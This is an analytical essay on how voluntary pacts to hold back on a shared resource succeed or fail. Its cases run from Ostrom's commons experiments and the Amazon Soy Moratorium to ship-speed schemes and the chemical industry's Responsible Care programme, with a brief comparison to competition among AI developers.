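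**b < c < n × b**

Nobody gains by holding back alone, because b is less than c, but they would all gain if they all held back, because c is less than n × b. Suppose c is $10,000 a year, b is $3,000 a year and n is 8. A farmer who holds back alone loses $7,000 a year, the difference between c and b, while each of her neighbors gains $3,000 at no cost.

| Users holding back | Gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others | Total gain |
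|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 14 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 42 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 56 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 98 |
| 8 | 14 | – | 112 |

Four users who hold back together each come out 2 ahead. But any one of them could do better by free riding, because a user who starts pumping again saves 10 and loses 3, whatever the others do. If all eight are holding back and one leaves, her gain rises from 14 to 21. The same reasoning applies to each remaining user, until nobody is holding back.

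Here, C in the compliance condition is 7, so each user will keep her promise only if she expects at least 7 in sanctions and lost reputation for breaking it.

### A pact that needs four members

The users could create that penalty themselves. Suppose their pact takes effect only when four have signed and ends if membership falls below four. If exactly four have signed, any member who leaves ends the pact. She saves 10 by pumping again but loses the 12 she gained from the four users' restraint, so her net gain falls from 2 to zero, and she therefore stays.

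Nobody else has a reason to join. A fifth member would get 5, less than the 12 she already gets as an outsider. A pact of five would also shrink back to four, since any member could leave without ending it. The pact is therefore stable at exactly four members.

The threat to end the pact is believable because three users who carried on alone would each lose 1. A higher threshold makes the threat less believable. With a threshold of eight, if one member left, the other seven would still gain 11 each by carrying on, so they would be tempted to ignore the clause ending the pact. A member who expected this would leave, even though she would lose her whole gain of 14 if the pact ended.

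Even when the clause works, the users together get only half of the possible 112. Outsiders also do six times as well as members, so each of the eight users may wait for four others to sign, and the pact may never start.

A pact with a threshold is fragile too. If a broken well or a bad harvest raised one member's cost from 10 to 13, she would do better to leave. The pact would then collapse, and the other seven users would lose 54 between them. A false accusation could also end the pact. The pact still needs monitoring, because a member who secretly pumps gains 9 if nobody notices and nothing if the pact collapses, compared with 2 if she complies. She will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least seven in nine, or about 78 percent.

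### Talk and fines in the laboratory

People do not always behave as this arithmetic predicts. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether users of a shared resource could keep an agreement without an outside enforcer. Their experiments compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine each other, and groups that could do both.

In each round, eight people divided their tokens between a safe market, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared market that paid less per token as the group put more in. If the group invested X tokens in the shared market, it earned, in cents,

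**23X − 0.25X²**

and each person received a share in proportion to the tokens they had put in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared market, where each earned 14 cents. Self-interested players should put in 64, where each token earns only 7 cents. At that point, the last token earns its owner 5.25 cents, slightly more than the safe market pays, and costs the other seven players 14 cents between them.

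Ostrom's book reports the results as a share of the maximum profit, counting only what the group earned above the safe return. Groups with 10 tokens per person and no way to talk reached 37 percent, close to the prediction. When each person had 25 tokens, and so could do more damage, the groups did slightly worse than if they had left the shared market alone. The 25-token groups give the clearest comparison:

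| What the group could do | Share of maximum profit | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Fine each other | 39% | Gains wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
| Talk, and choose their own fines | 93% | 90% |

A summary table in the same book lists the result for repeated talk as 73 percent instead of 62. After fees and fines are subtracted, repeated talk did better than talking once and then fining if the figure is 73 percent, but worse if it is 62. Groups that chose their own fines come out ahead with either figure.

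Nothing enforced the promises players made in these discussions, and they learned only the group's total investment, so they could not tell who had cheated. Even so, members of the 25-token groups broke their agreements only 13 percent of the time. They were indignant when the total was too high, and according to Ostrom, a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the culprit keep to the agreement again.

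Fines worked badly when players couldn't talk, because players had to pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. A few seem to have used fines for revenge on people who had invested little. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom reports the 90 percent figure, the highest return in any of these experiments, for groups that chose their own fines. But only six groups had that choice, and all their members had played before. Four adopted fines, while the other two averaged 56 percent and broke their agreements 42 percent of the time. Because the groups decided for themselves whether to use fines, the four that did may simply have had more cooperative members.

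Later experiments support talking more clearly than fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on a computer game in which people harvested tokens from a shared area. Talking raised their joint harvest, but costly fines did not. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, fines did not increase cooperation even among people who could also talk. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2021) found that combining talk and fines worked better than either alone when some people gained more from cooperation than others, though groups still fell well short of the maximum. Real users rarely gain equally, so they would probably do worse than the near-perfect results from 1992.

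Villagers in rural Colombia who depended on local forests behaved much like the American students. In a wood-gathering version of the game, they earned 58 percent of the best possible return when they couldn't talk and 76 percent when they could. In other villages, researchers announced an official limit, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection each round and a fine for exceeding it. These villagers took more wood than those who had only talked. The researchers concluded that the rule had weakened people's concern for the group. However, at those odds a fine has to be at least sixteen times what a person gains by cheating to cancel the expected gain, so the result may not apply to strict enforcement.

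The experiments with outsiders are the most worrying for any voluntary pact. Schmitt, Swope and Walker let six of the eight players talk and kept the other two apart. When nothing limited what the two outsiders could invest, the six reached an agreement in only 31 percent of rounds and broke it half the time. The group earned 6 percent of the maximum, compared with 80 percent when the experimenters limited the outsiders' choices. The outsiders' own investments did some of the damage, but their presence also let insiders who cheated blame them for the extra tokens.

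### What lasting commons have in common

Outside the laboratory, some communities have shared pastures, forests and canals for centuries. Ostrom spent years looking for the specific rules that explained their success, but gave up because the rules varied so much. Her team found 27 ways of deciding who could use a resource and 112 rules for how much users could take, or when and where they could take it. She looked instead for broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked, and published eight of them in 1990 as "design principles".

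*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) splits three of these principles in two and tests the resulting set against 77 cases. A case fits a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. Many case studies did not discuss every principle, so the total number of cases differs by principle.

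| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 20 | 2 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Someone monitors the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
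| Penalties start small and grow | 25 | 11 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| Larger systems are organized in layers | 34 | 17 |

Of the 28 communities whose monitors answered to the users, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 whose monitors did not. In one Nepali forest, households hired and paid the guards themselves. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no say over their work, and people were cutting too much timber by the end of the study. Villages in the Italian Alps instead gave anyone who caught a rule-breaker a share of the fine. This gave neighbors a reason to take the trouble to watch, which the neighbors of a farm under easement don't have.

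These are associations, and causation can run the other way. A study of 95 forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. A legal restriction also seems to achieve little without local monitoring. Ostrom cites a comparison of 163 forests in which officially protected ones were no denser than the rest. She also cites a study that found denser forests where user groups monitored more.

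No single principle guarantees success. *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) recoded 69 of the same cases and found that successful communities followed an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles, while failed ones followed 4.3. The most important principles depended on the resource. Clear rules about who belonged mattered more for mobile resources like tuna, while monitoring mattered more for stationary ones like forests.

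### Do the principles only suit villages?

Some critics object that the principles assume a fixed group with a fixed territory. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, move with the rain, share some grazing areas, and negotiate access to others as they go. A rule that defined exactly who belonged where could harm them. Others warn that a powerful family or an official can take over a village assembly that looks democratic on paper.

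Cox and colleagues found that most of this criticism was theoretical and that studies with field evidence were generally favorable. This only partly answers the criticism, because those studies mostly concern communities managing a local resource. They cannot show whether the principles would work for a large group of strangers whose membership keeps changing. Even among local forests, Ostrom notes, those most likely to regrow were small or medium-sized and had little commercial value. Their users face a low C, so these forests are poor evidence of what happens when restraint means giving up much more.

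### An easement on groundwater

Farmers in Colorado's San Luis Valley have tried to combine an easement with rules for the whole group. The valley is a high desert where they grow potatoes, barley and alfalfa with water from the Rio Grande and from wells. After a severe drought in 2002, the state required the valley's irrigators to restore the aquifers to a sustainable level. If they fail, the state could shut down thousands of wells.

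Colorado Open Lands' *Peachwood Farms* describes what the land trust calls the country's first groundwater conservation easement. Ron Bowman agreed to permanently stop irrigating his 1,800-acre farm. According to Circle of Blue's *Tax Incentives Find New Purpose for Conserving Water in American West*, he had been using about 2,000 acre-feet of water a year and gets a tax credit based on the value of that water. Land Trust Alliance's *A new model for protecting land and water in drought-prone Colorado* reports that Colorado Open Lands, which holds the easement, also paid him.

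An easement on one farm cannot stop the neighbors from pumping the water that its owner saves. In the valley, groups of farmers called subdistricts tax themselves to reduce pumping across many farms, and the threat of a state shutdown gives them a strong reason to succeed. They had been making progress until another drought in 2018. Colorado Open Lands reports that the drought left the aquifers nearly as low as when the effort began.

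The shared target also changes what the easement achieves. Suppose the farmers in a subdistrict must cut their pumping by 20,000 acre-feet a year. Bowman's 2,000 would leave the others 18,000 to cut, and if the subdistrict met the target exactly, the aquifer would recover no faster than it would have without the easement. The easement would save more water only if the farmers were otherwise going to miss the target, or if the state later relaxed it. Bowman seems to have wanted to spare his neighbors some of the cuts. He said giving up irrigation felt right if it meant they might keep farms that had been in their families for generations.

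While designing the easement, the land trust also used a state grant to hold listening sessions in every subdistrict for the people it would affect, according to Colorado Department of Natural Resources' *Upper Rio Grande Partnership PARA* (2021). The trust now plans easements that let farms keep irrigating with less water. These should appeal to more owners but will be harder to monitor. Satellite images easily show whether a desert field is being irrigated, but checking that a farm pumps no more than 70 percent of what it used to requires a reliable meter.

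In 2022 Colorado set aside $60 million to pay farmers in two river basins to help their aquifers recover, partly through such easements. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado has new tool for preserving aquifers for farming* reports that water managers from California to Kansas have asked Colorado Open Lands about the easements. But in a basin with no limit on total pumping, a government that bought them could pay one farmer to leave water that another farmer then pumps.

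### Is AI development a commons?

AI developers face much the same temptation to free ride as the irrigators who share an aquifer. They share what could be called a safety margin, meaning the time available to test a new system before rivals release theirs, and the public's willingness to tolerate mistakes. Developers can use up this margin by rushing. If one releases early, the others have less time to test if they want to keep up, but a developer that waits may lose customers to its rivals. Keeping new developers out is also difficult.

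*Design Principles for Global Commons* concludes that Ostrom's principles apply fairly well to global resources and to the risks of emerging technologies, but need some changes. The leading AI developers have some advantages over a large group of strangers, since they are few and can talk to each other. But they also have rivals who may never join a pact.

A farmer who leaves water in the ground leaves more for her neighbor to pump, but a developer that decides not to pursue a dangerous technique doesn't make it any easier for rivals to discover. Restraint by the most advanced developer could therefore slow everyone down. Once someone has discovered the technique, though, any number of others can use it, because knowledge isn't used up the way water is.

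Harm from AI development may not add up across developers the way water use adds up across irrigators. If four of eight irrigators stop pumping, they save roughly half the water. If any one of eight developers could cause a disaster alone, restraint by the other seven might achieve very little. A pact of four, or a conditional commitment with a similar threshold, might then require its members to give up a great deal while protecting almost nobody. Irrigators can also measure the water table every year and tighten their rules as it falls. Developers have no comparable way to measure the safety margin, and may learn that they have used it up only when something goes wrong.

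Perhaps the most important difference is who benefits. Irrigators live off the aquifer they protect, whereas much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who do not develop it. Suppose a developer still loses 10 by holding back, but its restraint is worth only 1 to each of the eight developers and 100 to the public. Even if all eight held back, each would lose 10 and gain 8, so they would have no reason to form a pact, however well they could communicate and monitor one another, unless someone outside the group made restraint worth more to them or free riding less attractive.

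## Can an outside broker hold competing firms to a joint restriction?

Soybean traders in Brazil once had as little reason to hold back as those developers. Saving the rainforest did not raise their profits, and if one trader refused soy from newly cleared land, a rival could buy it. Then Greenpeace ran a campaign that tied their soy to the destruction of the Amazon. The campaign nearly set off a boycott by major buyers, especially in Europe, according to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026). In 2006 the traders agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land.

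Greenpeace acted as a broker, an outside party that brings competitors into a joint voluntary restriction. Governments can be brokers too, as the White House was for the AI developers' pledges. The traders' agreement, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, is a good test of what a broker can do because it lasted almost twenty years and researchers measured its effects before it fell apart.

### How the traders kept watch

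The traders promised not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land deforested after July 22, 2008. This was stricter than Brazil's Forest Code, which requires landowners in the Amazon's forests to keep 80 percent of their property under native vegetation but lets them get permission to clear the rest. The pact excluded soy even from land cleared with permission after the cutoff date.

The Soy Working Group, made up of traders, environmental groups and government officials, used satellite images and the government's farm registry to check each season's crop. If a grower had legally cleared 100 hectares (about 250 acres) of forest in 2012 and planted soy there, the group would have found the new field and blocked her farm. The traders would then have stopped buying from her, even soy from fields her grandfather had cleared. If she had cleared only 20 hectares, she could have gone on selling,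 because the group blocked a farm only when it had turned more than 25 hectares of forest into soy. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur*.

In the 2022–23 season the group blocked about 2,000 properties, 5 percent of the total, with 250,000 hectares of soy. Their owners could still sell to cooperatives and smaller traders, though usually for less. The discount mattered because most of the market was closed to these owners. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) puts the signatories' share of Amazon soy purchases at about 90 percent. Rajão and colleagues put the share of the large multinationals among them at about 60 percent.

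The traders first meant the pact to be temporary and renewed it for short periods. In 2016 all the parties agreed to continue it until Brazil's public protection of the forest was good enough to replace it. It remained voluntary throughout, so it depended on the R term in the compliance condition, the losses a trader expected if customers found out that it had cheated or left.

### Did the pact save forest?

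The simplest evidence is where growers put their new fields. Before the pact, nearly a third of soy expansion in the Amazon directly replaced forest. Of the 6 million hectares that growers added between 2008 and 2024, only 4 percent directly replaced forest, by Rajão and colleagues' count. In the Cerrado, a neighboring savanna the pact did not cover, 25 to 30 percent of new soy still replaces native vegetation, according to Barros (2026), in *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF*.

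These figures could still overstate what the pact achieved. A grower might have bought an old pasture for soy, and the rancher who sold it might have cleared forest for a new one. The government was also fining more people for illegal clearing in the Amazon during the same years.

Rausch and colleagues therefore rely on an earlier study, which two of them helped write, of all the clearing in areas at risk of soy expansion. It compared deforestation during the pact's first ten years with an estimate of what would have happened without the pact, and found 35 percent less, or 1.8 million hectares spared. That implies landowners cleared about 3.3 million hectares instead of 5.1 million. Much of the benefit was outside soy farms, because people often clear forest in the hope of selling the land later, and land that can never supply the main soy traders is worth less to a buyer. Some of the pressure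 probably leaked to the Cerrado, but the researchers still call the pact the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever tried.

The authors had a stake in the result. Two of the six work for Greenpeace and WWF-Brazil, which belonged to the Soy Working Group and defended the pact in court, and WWF-Switzerland funded the research. However, the data and code are public, and the 35 percent estimate dates from 2020, well before the court case.

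In the main dissenting study, from the Brazilian Institute for Competition and Innovation, the economist Cristiano Oliveira and the lawyer Eduardo Gaban found that the pact's effect on deforestation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They attribute the 83.5 percent fall in Amazon clearing between 2004 and 2012 to government policy, citing satellite monitoring, limits on farm credit and a federal list of municipalities prioritized for enforcement. Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, used the study in court. Barros reports that Oliveira and Gaban had both attended meetings at the antitrust agency alongside farm lobby representatives. They told him they had worked independently and without pay.

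Oliveira and Gaban left the priority municipalities out of their analysis because they thought the pact's effect there couldn't be separated from the government's. This difficulty is real, but people cleared the most forest in those municipalities, so the pact had the most clearing to prevent there. A study that excludes them could easily miss a large effect.

Oliveira and Gaban also argue that the pact could not have mattered much, because soy accounts for only 2.4 percent of the clearing. But that figure is the share of land cleared since 2008 that was growing soy in breach of the pact, and a pact that worked would have kept it low. Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil objects that they should not have judged the pact by total deforestation, since it was aimed only at soy. His objection is weak, because the *Science* article he co-wrote finds that many of the pact's benefits lay outside soy farms.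 The better criticism is that Oliveira and Gaban left some places out.

### Growers who never signed

Unlike the farmer at the edge of town, who signed her own easement and received a tax deduction for it, Brazil's growers never signed the pact that restricted the use of their land and received nothing in return. Aprosoja told Bouças (2026), in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*, that the pact was "a private restriction with no legal basis and no compensation" and that small and medium growers who had always obeyed the law suffered most.

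Few growers seem to have lost much in this way. Rausch and colleagues estimate that landowners had legally cleared about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land since 2008, mostly on properties that do not grow soy. Existing soy farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left they could legally clear, less than 1 percent of the Amazon's soy area, and 1.7 million hectares of older cleared land to expand onto. In *Moratória da Soja versus Incentivos Fiscais*, Bandeira (2025), an auditor for the state of Mato Grosso, thought it reasonable to assume that most of the blocked soy stood on legally cleared land. But the traders' association later found that 97 percent of the clearing on blocked properties had been unauthorized.

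The growers also said the pact lowered their prices. Rausch and colleagues compared average farm-gate prices in areas under the pact with those in nearby areas outside it and found no systematic difference. Oliveira and Gaban found lower prices in a survey of 1,091 growers in Mato Grosso, but the growers volunteered and reported their own figures, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

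But a few farmers can take a real loss while the average price barely changes. If the 5 percent of farms on the blocked list sold their soy for 10 percent less, the average price would fall by only half a percent, which a comparison between regions would hardly detect. So the price data are good evidence that the traders did not use the pact to hold down prices in general, but not that a grower with a permit to clear her land lost nothing.

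### Two threats with the same deadline

Soy growers had little influence over European supermarkets but a lot in the states where they farmed. Mato Grosso grows about 29 percent of Brazil's soy. In October 2024 its legislature denied state tax benefits to companies that join agreements limiting farming on land that environmental law does not protect (Assembleia Legislativa de Mato Grosso's *Lei nº 12.709, de 24 de outubro de 2024* (2024)). Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws.

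The second threat came from a committee of Brazil's lower house, which complained to the national antitrust agency, CADE. In August 2025 the agency opened a case against two trade associations and some 30 companies, on the theory that competitors who agree on what not to buy are a cartel. It ordered them to stop sharing data about soy purchases and end their audits. The order left traders free to refuse soy from blocked farms, but without the data and audits they could not have known which farms to refuse or whether their rivals were refusing them too.

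| Date | Mato Grosso's tax law | Antitrust case |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | State passes the law, to start in January 2025 | – |
| December 2024 | A Supreme Court justice suspends it | – |
| April 2025 | He lets the main ban start in January 2026 | – |
| August 2025 | – | Agency orders an end to data sharing and audits |
| September 2025 | – | Agency's tribunal delays the order to January 2026 |
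| November 2025 | Supreme Court confirms the start date | Justice suspends the case |
| January 2026 | Ban takes effect and the traders leave | – |
| August 2026 | Supreme Court upholds the law | Supreme Court ends the case |

The price data gave the traders a partial answer to the cartel charge. But the commissioner in charge of the case argued that swapping information about suppliers and sales volumes can harm competition even if nobody discusses prices (CADE). Any shared monitor raises this problem, because competitors cannot check one another's restraint without learning something about one another's business. De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), in *Reviver a Moratória da Soja*, thought the pact's loopholes needed closing, but objected that CADE was treating conservation as the state's job alone.

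The fines could have reached 20 percent of a company's annual turnover, but the tax laws probably did more to end the pact. Justice Flávio Dino had suspended the antitrust case in November, so only the tax ban was in force when the traders left in January.

Bandeira's tables show that signatories received R$4.77 billion in tax breaks from Mato Grosso between 2020 and 2023, although his text gives the total as R$4.6 billion. Bunge, one of the largest traders, received R$1.51 billion, or about R$378 million a year. In the compliance condition, the law added that amount to Bunge's C, while the forest, the soy and the customers stayed the same. A source told reporters at the end of December that most companies would rather leave than lose the money (The Star, *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact*, 2025).

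Within days Abiove, the association of the main soy traders, told Mato Grosso that it and many of its members were quitting the pact. It added that any company could stay in if it gave up its tax breaks. By July the pact's website listed no signatories (Mongabay, *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest*, 2026).

### Lawful and still abandoned

The Supreme Court ruled on August 12, 2026, after mediation failed. It found the pact constitutional and ended the antitrust case and the lawsuits against it, including a claim for more than R$1 billion in damages. In the same judgment, it upheld the state laws that had driven the traders out.

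Dino, who wrote the leading opinion, saw no contradiction, reasoning that companies may buy as selectively as they like and a state may set conditions on its tax breaks. Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, voted against the tax laws, because he thought a state should not use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment. Three other justices disagreed with the majority about the pact. One of them, Dias Toffoli, considered it a cartel but thought the antitrust agency should decide. He also doubted that it protected anything, since an owner who could not sell soy from a cleared field could use the field for something else (TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*).

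Campaigners urged the companies to return to the pact. But Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental* reported that Abiove's president thought a return unlikely, and Abiove's statement referred to the pact in the past tense. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) reported that the growers' association in Mato Grosso promised to fight any agreement that revived the pact's restrictions.

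The ruling protects traders that rejoin the pact from antitrust fines, but they would still lose their tax breaks. And if only one trader rejoined, its rivals would buy the soy it refused, which is the free-riding problem that the pact had solved in 2006.

Leaving the pact together was also safer for the traders than leaving one at a time. A food company that objects to soy from cleared land can drop one trader and buy from another, but it cannot easily punish all of them at once. European retailers pressed the traders to keep to the pact's terms, but the European Union buys only about 19 percent of Amazon soy, while China buys 30 percent. A trader can therefore send Europe the soy least linked to land clearing and sell the rest elsewhere.

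Mato Grosso's law makes one exception that may matter more than the ruling. A company keeps its tax breaks if it applies stricter standards to obey the law of the country where it sells the soy. It can therefore comply with a European import ban on soy from deforested land and keep the tax breaks, but it loses them if it merely promises European customers not to sell them such soy. Foreign governments can also press the state directly. In June 2026 the US trade representative cited Mato Grosso's law as part of the legal basis for a 25 percent tariff on Brazil.

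### Clearing fell anyway

Rausch and colleagues projected that without the pact landowners would clear an extra 1.4 million hectares over the next decade, give or take 670,000. So far, clearing seems to be falling instead. Satellite alerts of new clearing in the Amazon were 37.5 percent lower from August 2025 to May 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, according to Brazil's space research institute, Inpe (2026). The official estimate for the full year to July was 333,500 hectares, down 41.8 percent and the lowest since records began in 1988 (Último Segundo's *Desmatamento cai 41,8% na Amazônia e 23,8% no Cerrado em um ano* (2026)). In Mato Grosso itself, alerts fell by 49 percent (IPAM's *Decline in Alerts Paves the Way for Zero Deforestation in the Amazon*).

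These figures support neither Aprosoja's claim to the Supreme Court that they refuted the alarm about the pact's collapse nor Abiove's reply that they confirmed its lasting benefits. The projection was for more clearing than if the pact had survived, and total clearing can fall for other reasons while that difference grows. The government had gone back to fining landowners and banning the use of illegally cleared land, and federal police had opened almost 8,000 investigations into environmental crimes since 2023. The traders were also still in the pact for the first five months of the year the figures cover.

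The new figures make the projection look high, though. An extra 1.4 million hectares over ten years is 140,000 a year, or 42 percent of what landowners cleared in the latest year. The researchers equate the 1.4 million hectares to about 17 percent of the clearing in the past decade, which averaged roughly 820,000 hectares a year. If the pact's effect shrinks in proportion to overall clearing, the extra would be only about 57,000 hectares a year, which is 17 percent of the latest year's total.

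The loss may be greater when enforcement weakens. Deforestation in the Amazon rose by about 60 percent under President Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022), according to Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado*. The pact did not prevent that, but Rajão and colleagues note that growers still planted very little soy on newly cleared forest in those years. If a future government stopped enforcing the Forest Code, the traders' refusal to buy would no longer be there to protect the forest.

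### Krill boats and container ships

Greenpeace helped broker a smaller pact in 2018, after campaigning against krill fishing near Antarctic penguin colonies. Companies responsible for about 85 percent of the krill catch agreed to keep their boats away from colonies on the Antarctic Peninsula during the breeding season, and later stopped fishing in Hope Bay all year. The companies' association reports that the boats have almost always stayed out of these areas. The companies give up little, since their boats can fish farther along the coast. The international commission that manages the fishery already requires satellite tracking and observers on board, so violations would be easy to detect.

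But the companies agreed only to move their boats, not to catch less. In 2025 the fleet reached the commission's limit of 620,000 tonnes for the first time, and the fishery had to close early. Even if the pact works perfectly, whales and penguins outside the zones could be left with less to eat.

Ship speeds allow a closer comparison of requests, payments and rules. Slower ships are less likely to kill whales. Large ships broadcast their position and speed, so anyone can check whether they slow down. The main drawback for a ship is delay, since slowing from 15 knots to 10 over 30 nautical miles adds an hour to the trip.

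Simply asking firms to hold back has worked badly. When US authorities asked ships to slow down in the Santa Barbara Channel off California, where blue whales feed, speeds barely changed. In 2014, local agencies and conservation groups instead offered $2,500 for each slow trip, and seven shipping lines joined. Because these lines chose to take part, the trial could not show how other lines would have responded to the same offer.

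Since 2008, larger ships on the US Atlantic coast have had to travel at 10 knots or less in certain areas and seasons to protect right whales. Many ignored the rule at first, and compliance improved after the government began to fine them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US agency in charge, put compliance at 81 percent in the 2018–19 season. The agency also asks ships to slow down voluntarily when someone sights whales outside those areas, but it found that few did. This is the fairest of these comparisons because the rule and the voluntary request cover the same coast, the same whales and many of the same ships.

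Vancouver's port authority got a much better response without a legal rule. In 2017 it asked ships to slow down in a strait where endangered killer whales feed, and 61 percent took part. Participation later rose above 80 percent, about as high as under the American rule. The port had planned the slowdown with shipping companies and with the local pilots who guide ships through the strait, so someone on each bridge knew about the request. It also recorded who took part. A request to a few known companies, from a port they will visit again, is harder to ignore than a radio notice to any passing ship. But the slowdown delayed ships by little more than an hour, and nobody has tested whether the same ships would accept a delay of a day.

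### What a broker can and cannot supply

Greenpeace solved a problem that the traders could not easily have solved themselves. A trader that refused soy on its own would have lost business, but a boycott threatened all the traders at once, and because they gave way together, none lost ground to a rival. The threat was credible because the traders' customers had brands to protect.

The Soy Working Group then gave the companies a single list of blocked farms. If thirty companies had each kept their own list, they would have paid more and disagreed about which farms to block, and a grower refused by one might have sold to another. A shared list could outlast the pact. Rausch and colleagues point out that a 2023 decree already lets Brazil's environment ministry publish a list of properties with no deforestation since 2008, which any buyer could use. They have a lower opinion of a scheme run by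 federal prosecutors, in which each company hires its own auditors to check a sample of its purchases for illegal clearing.

The fixed date also mattered. A grower who cleared forest in 2009 was permanently excluded, so growers had nothing to gain by clearing first and waiting for forgiveness. Some people have proposed moving the date to 2020 to match the European rules. That would reward everyone who cleared land between the two dates and give others reason to expect the date to move again.

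A broker cannot make outsiders accept the pact's costs. Greenpeace could threaten the traders with the loss of their customers, but it had nothing to offer the growers and no way to stop a state from taxing the traders more heavily for taking part. The traders' tax breaks in Mato Grosso were worth about R$1.2 billion a year. That is about R$20,000 a year for each of the 60,000 hectares that soy farms could still lawfully clear, so paying those growers to leave their trees standing might have cost much less than the traders stood to lose. The bill would be far larger if every owner of forest suitable for soy could claim payment. Rausch and colleagues count 9.1 million hectares of such forest that owners could lawfully clear, and the same sum would come to only R$131 per hectare a year.

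## Does industry self-regulation change what firms do?

The soy traders answered to an outside broker. Many industries have no such broker and write their own rules, usually through a trade association. People in an industry often understand its risks better than officials do, so self-regulation can be well informed. But the association has to police the firms that fund it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox set out two predictions about how joining an industry association affects firms' conduct. The first is that membership improves conduct even if the association never punishes anyone, because chief executives do not like to look bad in front of their peers, firms absorb new norms, and members teach one another better ways to run a plant. The second is that weak performers join to shield themselves from criticism. Economists call this adverse selection, because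 the association attracts the firms that will harm it most. Firms may also join and then slack off because nobody is checking, which is called moral hazard.

Suppose membership reduces a firm's losses from lawsuits and protests by a tenth, and costs $400,000 a year in dues and paperwork. A clean firm that expects to lose $1 million a year would save only $100,000, so it stays out. A dirty firm that expects to lose $10 million would save $1 million, so it joins. The association fills up with dirty firms, and membership keeps protecting them as long as outsiders cannot tell clean members from dirty ones.

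### The chemical industry's programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and the share of the public that viewed it favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except near the plants, so one firm's mistakes hurt the reputation of all of them. In 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

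Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Firms had to keep reducing their waste, though they could choose their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no members for falling short during the 1990s.

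Most chemical firms never joined, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

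Firms that polluted more than predicted and firms in dirtier lines of business were more likely to join. This fits the pessimistic prediction, but providing cover for pollution was probably not the only motive. Large firms and those with well-known names also joined more often, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

After joining the programme, members improved slightly more slowly than other firms, by about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began, and found that the yearly fall in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. One explanation they suggest is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to the firms outside the programme.

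The evidence that membership slowed firms' improvement is weak, though. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was not very informative either way. King and Lenox were more confident that Responsible Care had failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it had slowed it.

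Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem of who joins more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there.

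They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would offset almost four years of decline. But the method assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects plants in Louisiana only through Responsible Care. If Dow responded to that pressure by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the programme. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found an increase in only some versions of the analysis. It is therefore much safer to conclude that membership did not reduce pollution than that it added 15.9 percent.

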